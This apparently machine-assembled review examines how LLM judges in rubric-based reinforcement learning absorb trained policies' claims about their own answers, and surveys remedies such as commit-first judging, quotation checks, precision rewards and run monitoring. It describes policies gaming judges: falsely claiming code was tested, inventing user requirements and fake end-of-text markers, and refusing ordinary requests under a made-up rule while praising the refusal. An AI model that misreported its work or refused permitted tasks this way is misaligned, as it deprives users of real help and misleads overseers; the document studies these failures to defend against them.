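*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit the second test. GPT-4o reads a judge's verdict and rationale, with instructions not to assess the code, and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. This would catch a judge that praises a program and then rejects it. Researchers could run the same check after deleting from the rationale every sentence that came from the answer's description of itself.

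Even if a judge repeats a claim in its rationale and its verdict depends on that claim, writing the rationale may not have caused the dependence. The claim could have influenced the judge directly, and the rationale could simply reflect that influence. Researchers can test this by comparing the same judge with and without a rationale, or by deleting the repeated sentence from the rationale and having the judge continue from the edited text to a verdict.

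The order of the output also matters, because each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. A rationale that comes after the verdict therefore cannot have changed the verdict.

### Two arguments about written reasons

The argument that written reasons protect a judge has four premises:

1. A judge that returns only a grade can rely on a general impression, which confident claims may improve.
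2. To give a reason for each ruling, the judge has to look for the passage that supports it.
3. If the answer has no such passage, the judge will notice and write that the content is missing.
4. The verdict follows from the written reasons.

The argument that written reasons make matters worse also has four:

1. The judge composes its rationale from the text in its prompt, and the policy wrote much of that text.
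2. Self-advocacy already reads like an assessment, so the judge can reuse it with few changes.
3. Once the judge has written "the response meets every requirement", the claim looks like the judge's own finding.
4. The verdict follows from the written reasons.

The two arguments share their last premise but differ on what the judge will write. The protective argument is weakest at its third premise, because a judge looking for a derivation may accept the sentence "the full derivation is given above" in place of one. In the opposing argument, the second premise is the weakest, because a judge that could reuse the policy's wording may still check it first.

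Reasoning makes judges more accurate on ordinary answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet a judge trained on the longest kind of reasoning rewarded a policy for refusing requests and praising its own refusals.

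In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote made the smaller Qwen2.5 judge accept more near-empty answers. The judge can't have absorbed claims from these answers, because a blank space or the word "Solution" contains no claims. Written reasoning can evidently make a judge worse in other ways, so a higher false-positive rate is not enough to show that a judge absorbed an answer's claims.

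### What GPT-4.1 wrote

The most detailed example of a judge adopting a policy's framing is in the appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper. A user asked for a Python script that outputs screenshots from a video file at 10-second intervals. The answer came from the Llama policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge.

The policy wrote a script and added the note "tested on macOS Python 3.10", although it could only write text. It then restated the user's request, adding requirements that the answer have exactly two headings, "Answer only" and "Requirements", include the text "moviepy pillow", and end with the word "done". It also required the script to be exactly the code it had just written. The policy repeated its script in this format, declared the output correct and complete, and added many false end-of-text markers.

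GPT-4.1 compared this answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Its instructions required it to write its own answer before judging the two answers, which should have given it an independent standard. It first wrote that it would follow the user's "strict formatting and content requirements", although the user had set no format. Its own answer then reproduced the policy's code, with the same two headings and the word "done" at the end.

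Next, GPT-4.1 listed seven "User Requirements", all taken from the policy's answer. The list omitted the user's actual request for screenshots every 10 seconds. GPT-4.1 called o3-mini's script incorrect because it lacked the required headings, used a different video library and did not contain the required code. No other model could have met the code requirement, since the code appeared only in the policy's answer. GPT-4.1 rated the policy's answer "significantly better".

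It also described the policy's answer as "exactly correct". The script uses a "screenshot" method that the MoviePy video library does not appear to provide, so it would probably fail when run. GPT-4.1 had copied the same method call into its own answer, so comparing the two answers could not reveal the mistake.

The judgment also contains a closer match to the policy's self-advocacy. The policy claimed that its output "does not include any unnecessary information", and GPT-4.1 wrote, "No extra information is included." But the policy had repeated its script and instructions several times. GPT-4.1 may have copied the claim, or the false end markers may have led it to treat only one formatted block as the answer. It never mentioned the supposed test on macOS, so its rationale gives no sign that the claimed verification helped.

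The invented requirements clearly passed the first two steps, since GPT-4.1 repeated them and used them as its main reasons. The verdict very probably depended on them too, because the judgment contains little else against o3-mini's script. But Liu and colleagues did not report deleting the requirements and judging again. The requirements also misdescribe the task rather than make a claim about the answer, although they made the policy's claim of full compliance look true.

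### A judge that repeated the praise

Liu and colleagues also print the reasoning that their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave for the refused essay on successful habits. The judge wrote that the answer "correctly refused the request, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". This repeats the policy's praise of its own refusal with only one noun changed.

The judge repeated the praise before giving its score, but it had already accepted the invented rule against essays as a real policy and called the refusal correct. The praise may therefore have supplied the wording of the rationale without raising the score.

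The judge's prompt also warned about answers crafted to score well. The judge addressed this warning in its written reasons but wrongly concluded that there was "no adversarial content".

Both judgments are single examples chosen to illustrate a problem, so they show that judges can reason this way but not how often they do. The judged answers also came from policies that combined several tricks, and a plain "this answer is correct" might not have swayed the judges.

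### Solving the problem before comparing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests a more general form of the problem, in which the answer itself sways the judge. The judge was Qwen3-4B, and the answers came from a policy trained on its verdicts on school mathematics problems. Even the ordinary judge prompt included an instruction to solve each mathematics problem independently.

A stricter "recompute" prompt told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Under a different procedure, the judge could still see the policy's answer but had to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing the two, and it accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

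The policy answered roughly 90 of the 128 test problems wrongly, so these rates correspond to about 64 wrong acceptances versus one. The difference is far too large to be chance. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it was the judge under the commit-first procedure.

### How the bound reveals anchoring

The paper derives a limit on how many wrong answers an independent judge should accept. Let A be the policy's answer, S the judge's own answer and G the correct one. The judge accepts only when S = A. If A is wrong and the judge accepts it, then S must be wrong too, because it is the same answer. Therefore:

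P(accept | A is wrong) = P(S = A | A is wrong) ≤ P(S ≠ G | A is wrong)

The last term is the judge's own error rate on the problems that the policy got wrong. In other words:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

For example, if the judge would solve 93 of 100 such problems, it can accept at most seven wrong answers. It would usually accept fewer, because its mistake would also have to match the policy's.

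Independence matters because researchers measure the judge's accuracy when it works alone. If the policy's answer doesn't influence S, that accuracy still applies when the judge can see the answer. If the judge tends to reach the answer it has just read, it will make more mistakes than it does alone, and its false-positive rate can exceed the limit. The paper calls this "anchoring".

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which gives a limit of 7%. Strictly, its accuracy should be measured only on the problems that the policy got wrong, which may be harder. Those problems make up about 70% of the set, so even if all the judge's errors fell on them, the limit would be only about 10%. The recompute judge's 71.9% was far above both limits.

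The paper also converts the excess over the limit, Δ, into a minimum amount of information that passed from the policy's answer to the judge's. This minimum is 2Δ² nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Here Δ is 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, so the minimum is 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. An independent judge's answer would carry no information about the policy's answer beyond what the question implies.

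This calculation assumes that the recompute judge solved the problem and then compared the results. A judge could also exceed the limit by approving a plausible answer without solving the problem, or by finding a mismatch and accepting the answer anyway. Exceeding the limit shows that the judge did not both solve the problem independently and act on the comparison, but it does not show which step failed.

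The judge may have skipped solving the problem because of the output format. The standard judge returned a score for correctness, a score for the working and then an explanation, all within 256 tokens. If the recompute prompt kept this format, the judge had no place to write a solution before its score. The 71.9% might then mostly reflect the judge failing to follow the instruction, whereas the commit-first procedure forced it to produce an answer. Either way, the instruction to solve the problem had little effect until the procedure enforced it.

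### Where committing first may not help

GPT-4.1 also wrote its own answer first, but it copied the policy's answer. In the mathematics experiment, the policy's text left the question unchanged, so the judge could still solve the right problem. In the screenshot example, the policy's text led GPT-4.1 to misread the question, so writing its own answer didn't help it judge. Hiding the policy's text until the judge had written its own answer would have prevented this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that hiding the answer worked about as well on mathematics as having the judge commit to its own answer first, with false-positive rates of 1.0% to 1.2% on the full set of 1,319 test problems.

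Committing to a solution first also helps only if the judge can solve the task. In a test on programming problems, a model wrote 16 programs per problem, and the researcher compared how often the judge approved its preferred program with how often that program passed hidden tests. Committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 percentage points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that. The bound explains the pattern, because it allows a high false-positive rate when the judge usually gets the problem wrong.

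The experiment was designed to produce many errors. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with extended reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy on the full test set at about 20%. When policies could reason at length, they were 76% to 88% accurate before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. All the models were small, and nearly all the training used school mathematics.

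For self-advocacy, the main limitation is that the wrong answers contained plausible mistakes rather than explicit claims of correctness. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can accept a wrong solution, but not that it would believe the sentence "I have checked this".

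The commit-first procedure should still work against such sentences in mathematics, because acceptance depends only on whether two results match. Open-ended answers, such as advice about a sore neck, have no single result to match. For these, the paper suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but it leaves this to future work.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

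Both arguments about written reasons assume that the verdict follows from those reasons. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It asked judges to list the evidence for and against claims before ruling, and allowed them to rule for neither side. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. Some of these rulings may have been reasonable, since the opposing evidence could have been weak. But a judge that writes down a problem with an answer may still accept the answer.

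Judges' rationales usually support their verdicts, even when the verdicts are wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, had people infer the verdict from each rationale. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, people inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they could not tell. A developer who checks only that the reasons fit the verdict would therefore approve most of the wrong verdicts.

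A judge can also leave what influenced it out of its written reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers, kept the answers the same, and counted how often the judge mentioned the labels in its reasons. The shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first answer under the two label arrangements.

| Judge | Labels on the two answers | Task | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
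|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert or unknown source | Factual questions | 18 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative writing | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual questions | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual questions | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white author | Factual questions | 0 | 25% |

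The expert label affected GPT-4o's verdicts but never appeared in its written reasons. Qwen3-235B's reasons often mentioned the author's ethnicity, though its choices hardly changed. Searching written reasons for a claim would therefore miss influence like the label's and raise a false alarm about ethnicity.

The labels' influence was also harder to see in the judges' reasons when the work was open-ended. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 points on creative writing, where the labels appeared in 2% of the reasons, and 18 points on factual questions, where they appeared in 10%.

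These judges gave their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. A judge that reasons first might mention more of what influences it. It might also treat a policy's own claims differently from these labels, since it can quote the claims as part of the answer it is grading.

### When the reasons come first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares explanations written after the verdict with procedures that ask for more analysis. It tested five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and the researchers made one sound more confident without changing its facts. They measured how many explanations echoed the confident tone and how far verdicts moved towards the confident version.

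| Procedure | Explanations that echoed the tone | Shift in verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 48–67% | 4–11 points |
| Assessment by accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 50–70% | 8–14 points |
| Quoted evidence first, then scores based only on it | 18–26% | 0–2 points |

Asking the judges to consider separate criteria did not protect them, and their verdicts moved somewhat more than when they gave a brief explanation. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judges a way to reward an assertive tone. In the third procedure, a judge had to quote passages for each criterion before scoring, and it could not revise its notes or add evidence later. This fits the argument that looking at content helps only when the procedure requires the judge to find it before forming a preference.

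The explanations echoed the tone much more often than the verdicts changed, so here too the first step was more common than the third. The measure of echoing is rough because software scored it by text similarity, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The evidence-first procedure also produced ties on 82% to 94% of nearly equal pairs even without a cue. A tie is the right verdict on such pairs, but the result doesn't show how well the procedure would resist a confident wrong answer paired with a hesitant right one.

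### Judges trained only on verdicts

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that judges trained only on the verdict, in this case generative reward models, can match people's decisions while giving incorrect reasons. Even the strongest models it tested agreed with human reasons less than 40% of the time.

Training of this kind could encourage judges to absorb the claims. If claims of completeness are more common in good answers than in bad ones in a judge's training data, rationales that rely on those claims will often lead to the right verdict, and the training will reinforce them along with rationales that rely on the content.

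Adding human reasons to the training improved the judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, but such reasons are expensive to collect. The method in *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does not need them. It samples several rationales that reach the same correct verdict, assesses how well each one supports that verdict, and trains the judge to prefer those that support it better. This improved both verdicts and rationales on several benchmarks. A rationale that merely repeats an answer's praise of itself should do badly in such a comparison, unless whatever assesses the rationales also accepts the praise.

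### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests separately whether judges absorb self-advocacy. Moon and colleagues' judges all wrote explanations before ruling, while the judge in the science run wrote none. But the tasks, models and claims also differed, so comparing the two results cannot show what effect the explanations had.

A direct test would take wrong answers and separately vary whether the answer claims to be correct and whether the judge writes its reasons before the verdict. The acceptance rates below are invented to show two possible outcomes.

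| Judge | Without the claim | With the claim | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Rationale first, if reasons protect | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Rationale first, if reasons amplify | 15% | 40% | +25 points |

The test should measure how much the claim changes the judge's grades, because writing out reasons may make a judge stricter or more lenient with every answer. It would also need a version with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the claim, and it should include correct answers in case the judge rejects more of everything.

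If the claim had a larger effect on the judge that wrote reasons, researchers could delete only the sentences in its rationales that repeat the claim, then let the judge continue to a verdict. A large drop in acceptance would mean that the claim had influenced the judge through those sentences. Little or no drop would suggest that it had influenced the judge in some other way.

Some of the claims should come from policies late in training, because those claims have persisted through thousands of gradings. The judge may easily ignore a sentence that a researcher adds.

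## Ways to stop claims from earning reward

Having the judge produce its own answer first helps only when there is a single result to compare. Open-ended tasks need other ways to remove the extra reward for answers that claim to be correct or verified. The grading can ignore these claims, so that the policy gains nothing by adding or omitting them. It can also penalize them, but this discourages honest claims as well.

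### Forbidding the claim

He and colleagues added two questions to every rubric after their policy began praising its own answers. One asks whether the response is free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other asks whether the response is complete, without a cut-off last sentence, and targets cases where the model keeps rewriting its answer until it runs out of space. The paper says the questions "fully address this issue", but elsewhere says only that they "effectively mitigate" it. As evidence, it compares sample answers but does not report how many answers still contained self-praise.

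The all-or-nothing reward probably made the first question more effective. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, including the two new ones, and the judge notices a boast and fails the answer on self-evaluation. If each criterion were worth a tenth of the reward, the boast would lose a tenth but could still raise the reward overall by persuading the judge to accept two criteria that the answer had missed. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one failure reduces the reward to zero, so a boast that the judge notices can never raise it. The all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on He and colleagues' own benchmark and the fractional one scored 53.6, but they did not report how often each produced self-praise.

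General criteria helped much less when added to a weighted rubric. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added one criterion requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and another requiring every statement to be correct. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained policy's medical answers with the untrained model's. The trained policy won 4.3% of the time with the extra criteria and 3.1% without them. On science questions, it won 42.5% of the time with them and 38.6% without. Neither criterion mentioned self-praise, but the small gains suggest that a policy can fail an added criterion and still earn reward from the rest of a long rubric.

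*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a stricter rule. The model compares its own answers in pairs using several rubrics, which include two rules meant to prevent reward hacking. The first forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The second forbids any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. This nearly bans self-advocacy, including short claims.

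For prompts with many detailed instructions, Moonshot also added a "hack-check layer" to detect answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The report does not compare training with and without these measures, so their effect is unknown. When grading, the model can also weigh its rules against its own judgement, so an answer may break a rule and still win.

The second rule exempts sentences that simply describe the content, so a judge that applied it literally could also exempt sentences that describe missing content. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' science run, for example, the policy described a derivation that it had left out.

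### Repairing the judge prompt

Liu and colleagues had less success with rules. Their judge prompt included a warning about answers crafted to score well, and its formatting was meant to keep the judge from treating such answers as instructions. After a policy learned the trick of refusing requests and praising its refusals, they changed the judge prompt's format, content and structure. They also targeted the trick specifically and added rules to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other text. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the trick, although its developer had trained it with prompt injection in mind.

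The judge trained by He and colleagues may have done better because of its training. Human experts ruled on each criterion and explained their rulings. The judge first learned to imitate these rulings on about 5,000 prompts, then went through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. Liu and colleagues also trained their judges, but on labels from the gold judge that the trick later fooled, so the source of the labels may matter more than whether a judge is trained.

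Timing is another possible explanation. A rule that applies from the first step removes the reward for clumsy claims before the policy can build on them. The repaired prompts were applied to a strategy already refined over more than a thousand training steps. But Liu and colleagues' general warning was also present from the start, so an early rule is not enough if the judge can't apply it.

The trick itself may explain more than either of these. The claim "All instructions are followed" is easy to check against an invitation with too many exclamation marks. The refusing policy's praise was much harder to catch because it was consistent with the rule the policy had invented. Training a new policy from the start with the most specific repaired prompt would show whether timing or the trick was the main problem.

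Broader changes to training did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues took a judge that does not reason before scoring and gave it a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also failed to prevent reward hacking in their runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such a penalty restored the quality of medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

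### Requiring a quotation

A judge can allow claims but not count them as evidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote a grading procedure of this kind for GPT-4o-mini, which receives the answer with its lines numbered. For each criterion, the judge decides both whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met and whether it is still met once text that only seeks credit is set aside. The judge must copy the supporting words exactly and give their line number. Software then checks the quotation, as in the regrading of the science run.

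One criterion in the rubric about the pH of water gives 9 points for mentioning that splitting water into ions absorbs heat. The lines in this table are invented.

| Line in the answer | What should happen |
|---|---|
| "Splitting water into ions absorbs heat." | The judge quotes the line and marks the criterion as met |
| "Ionisation and heat" (a heading) | The software removes any credit |
| "Discuss whether ionisation absorbs heat." | The software removes any credit |
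| "The role of heat is fully explained above." | The judge has to reject the line itself |

The last line is self-advocacy. The software can't stop it because the quotation is genuine, so only the instruction not to accept such claims protects the score. In the regrading, too, nearly all of the lost score came from the judge's new rulings.

The effect on training would be large. Answer B in the earlier group of four missed the criterion about heat and had an advantage of −0.04. If B added the last line and the judge accepted it, B's reward would rise to 1.00 and its advantage to +0.87, the same as that of answer A, which actually met all three criteria. If the judge rejected the line, B's advantage would stay at −0.04, with no penalty for making the claim.

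Some criteria, such as tone, concern the whole answer, and no single line can prove that an answer meets them. The prompt lets the judge rule on these criteria without a quotation, so claims might still influence those rulings. The prompt also requires the judge to be highly confident that an answer substitutes appearances for content before withdrawing credit. This protects honest answers but lets doubtful ones keep their credit.

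Wang, Shi and colleagues used the procedure to regrade and evaluate answers, never as the training reward. A policy trained against it might learn to write short, quotable lines that mention each topic without explaining it. Grading would also take more tokens, because the stricter judge writes two rulings, a quotation and an explanation for every criterion, while the training judge's marks took at most 512 tokens.

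### Making empty text expensive

A rubric usually rewards an answer for what it includes and rarely penalises what it adds. Ryu and colleagues call the rubric score recall, because it measures how much of the desired content is present. They added a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. With equal weight on both, the reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

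A language model first splits the answer into sentences and discards headings, greetings and transitions. A grader then matches each criterion the answer meets to the sentences that meet it. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The grader checks factual correctness separately.

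Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and earns 80% of the rubric's points. The table uses invented figures to show what could happen if the policy adds the sentence "all the warning signs are covered".

| Case | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The claim does not affect the rubric score | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The claim wins another tenth of the points | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
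| The grader also counts the claim as necessary and correct | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With the ordinary rubric reward, the third case would earn 0.90, so the precision term cancels almost all of the gain. The fourth case is possible because the grader that matches sentences to criteria is told to accept the earlier rulings, even when it disagrees with them. If the first ruling relied on the claim, the claim could then receive credit for supporting it, and the factual check would have to catch the error. The claim could also avoid the penalty if the model discarded it as organisational text before scoring, yet still affect the rubric score, which is based on the complete answer.

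The method worked well against padding. On medical prompts, precision rose from 25.5% with the ordinary reward to 53.2%, while rubric coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. The policy beat the untrained model in 68.0% of comparisons, up from 3.1%, and its answers were less than half as long. These results cover all unnecessary and incorrect text. Ryu and colleagues did not measure self-advocacy separately, so it is uncertain how much of it the method removes.

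*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical emergency, for example, one group might cover ruling out dangerous causes and another where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and an answer that meets it earns nothing for that group.

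A model can offset an ordinary penalty by earning points elsewhere, but once the failure clause applies, nothing else in the group can restore the group's points. The researchers tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points and the grouped reward by 2.2. Recommending a needless, risky test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 5.8.

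The edits did not include self-praise. The closest was naming an item without analysing it, which also earns credit for content the answer lacks. A developer could write a failure clause for empty claims, such as "not met if the answer only states that it covers the warning signs", but the judge would still have to recognise an empty claim. Grouping criteria can also increase the reward for a claim. If an answer meets three of four criteria worth 5 points each, a claim that wins the fourth would earn 5 points under the ordinary reward and 20 under the grouped one.

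The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 on physician-written criteria after training with the grouped reward, up from 26.0 after training without it but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. With grouping but no failure clauses, the policy scored 34.5, so most of the improvement came from the grouping. The extra work happens once per prompt, before training.

### Training the judge on bad examples

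Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject the near-empty answers that larger models had wrongly accepted. They sampled 20,000 of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution for each, and kept only the solution's first sentence, such as a statement that the problem requires finding an average. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to the original answers, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

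The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten test strings, none of which appeared in the training data. The 32-billion-parameter judge still accepted a lone comma as correct on about 5% of general questions. Grading of ordinary answers did not get worse, and the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the resistance came from the original data, since a judge trained on the 160,000 examples alone was already much harder to fool than most general-purpose models.

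The examples contained only openings, so resistance to claims such as "I have verified this" is untested. If the method were extended to such claims and every training example with one were labeled "wrong", the judge might learn to reject any answer that reports a check. A better set would put the same claim on right and wrong answers and keep the original labels, so that the claim would not indicate whether an answer is right.

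### Giving the judge something to check

Programs can check some requirements without a language model. *Kimi K2* describes using programs to check instructions about length and style, and a judge model only for instructions that need interpretation. In He and colleagues' dragon invitation, a program would have counted 14 exclamation marks even though the answer claimed to have five. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to flag factual sentences that the preceding text doesn't support. In principle, this judge could catch "I ran the tests" if the transcript contains no test.

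The same report describes training the judge alongside the policy, using the policy's answers to tasks with verifiable results, so that the judge keeps up as the policy changes. The judge could learn to discount claims such as "this is correct" in mathematics, and might then discount them in open-ended answers too. Moonshot intends this kind of transfer, but its report does not test it for self-advocacy. A policy could also learn to claim correctness only on tasks where the claim can't be checked.

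### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the judge unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria when calculating the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward for it on the steps that ignore that criterion. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. By contrast, Yang and colleagues point out that criteria against known faults, like those He and colleagues added, take work to write.

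They trained Qwen3 models and had a stronger judge grade the models' answers to prompts from other collections. The table gives the average results for the 8-billion-parameter policy late in training. Wrongly credited criteria are those the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected.

| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score | Wrongly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
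| Medical | None | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About half | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

Criterion dropout seems poorly suited to countering sweeping self-advocacy. Yang and colleagues show that dropout leaves an answer's expected advantage unchanged apart from a common scaling, and adds the most noise to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. If a claim like "This response meets all requirements" sways the judge equally on every criterion, it earns the same reward whichever criteria remain. Dropout should work better against narrow claims, such as a false statement about the word count.

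### Learning from a teacher instead of a judge

A claim can't raise the reward if the reward doesn't depend on a judge's grade. Wang, Shi and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which a claim spreads only if the teacher would also be likely to write it. This method needs a stronger teacher whose probabilities are available, and the policy stopped improving well short of the teacher's level.

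The training judge scored distillation alone below ordinary rubric training on all three benchmarks. Under the stricter quotation-based grading, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with distillation alone scored higher than the one given ordinary rubric training on science questions (0.705 versus 0.651), lower on research questions (0.614 versus 0.672), and almost the same on medical questions. Part of ordinary rubric training's earlier lead on science may therefore have been credit for content missing from the answers, although the two evaluations also used different judge models.

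Distillation followed by rubric training gave the best scores on all three benchmarks, and the earlier search found few self-advocating claims in the science run. However, rubric training uses the judge again, and a model trained for longer might still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Having a model teach itself is a less promising substitute. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of Qwen3-4B with access to the rubric taught a copy without it, and the copy's average over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6. That run had a smaller generation budget than the others, which may explain some of the fall.

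### Watching the run

A developer who can't prevent self-praise may still be able to stop training soon after the self-praise begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained policies with a built-in bonus for self-praise and built an agent to detect when reward hacking started. The agent placed the onset at step 482 in the VerInstruct run and step 454 in the HealthBench run, while their own analysis had placed it at steps 478 and 460. Monitors that examined training step by step missed three of the six affected runs.

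Errors of four and six steps are small, especially since the reference dates depend on the choice of thresholds. But these runs had one planted bias with a clear onset. An ordinary judge may weakly reward several habits, and the change may be more gradual. Detection also doesn't correct the reward, so the developer has to return to an earlier copy of the policy and fix the judge, or the same habit can develop again.

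Periodic grading by a stronger judge can also give warning during training. Yang and colleagues graded their policies every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. In one medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Stopping at the peak would have saved 360 steps of training. This check would not have exposed the refusing policy, because the stronger judge also scored it too highly.

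### The cost to honest reports

The main objection to penalising claims about an answer is that some are true and useful. *Kimi K2* partly concedes this in its section on limitations, which describes the rules as prohibiting "self-assessments, explicit disclaimers, or hedging language" and gives "I might be wrong" as an example. It warns that the judge may favour confident answers, and that the model may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous. The printed rule covers only explanations of why an answer is good, so the judge seems to apply it more broadly than its wording requires.

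This is a serious drawback, because judges may already mark down doubt, as they did with Moon and colleagues' beginner comments, and a rule against hedging would add to that pressure. When an agent has reviewed only some of a user's files, the most useful sentence in its report may be a self-assessment such as "I did not open the remaining 40."

A precision reward can also discourage checks that the answer prints in full. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, a policy trained with the ordinary reward correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force conservative. A conservative force would have done zero work, but the policy kept 2π. The policy trained for precision left this step out, which improved the answer. But a sound check might also count as unnecessary if no criterion required one. Adding a criterion for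 checks that the reader can repeat would protect such checks.

The remedies differ in how much honest reporting they might penalise. The question used by He and colleagues covers only very verbose self-evaluation, so it allows a one-line note about a check, but also a short false claim. Wang, Shi and colleagues more carefully instruct the judge not to penalise completed derivations or ordinary summaries, and not to let a self-praising sentence cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer. An honest report then neither raises nor lowers the score.

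Banning one kind of claim may also push the policy towards subtler ones. "This answer is complete" could become "the three causes are set out below", which reads like a description. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' second run, the answers switched from claims of compliance to outlines, but this is only indirect evidence because the researchers had changed the teacher's instructions rather than banning any claims. A direct test would ban a set of phrases during training, then have people search the answers for new phrases that serve the same purpose.

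When an answer's praise of itself can't be checked, giving it no credit seems safer than penalising it, because a judge that wrongly flags an honest sentence then does less harm. The rule can be more precise for reports of actions if software logs those actions and the policy can't edit the log. If the log shows that an agent opened 12 of 40 files, the reward can penalise "I reviewed all the files" and leave "I reviewed 12 of them" alone. In Kartik's terms, this raises the cost of lying without penalising honest reports.
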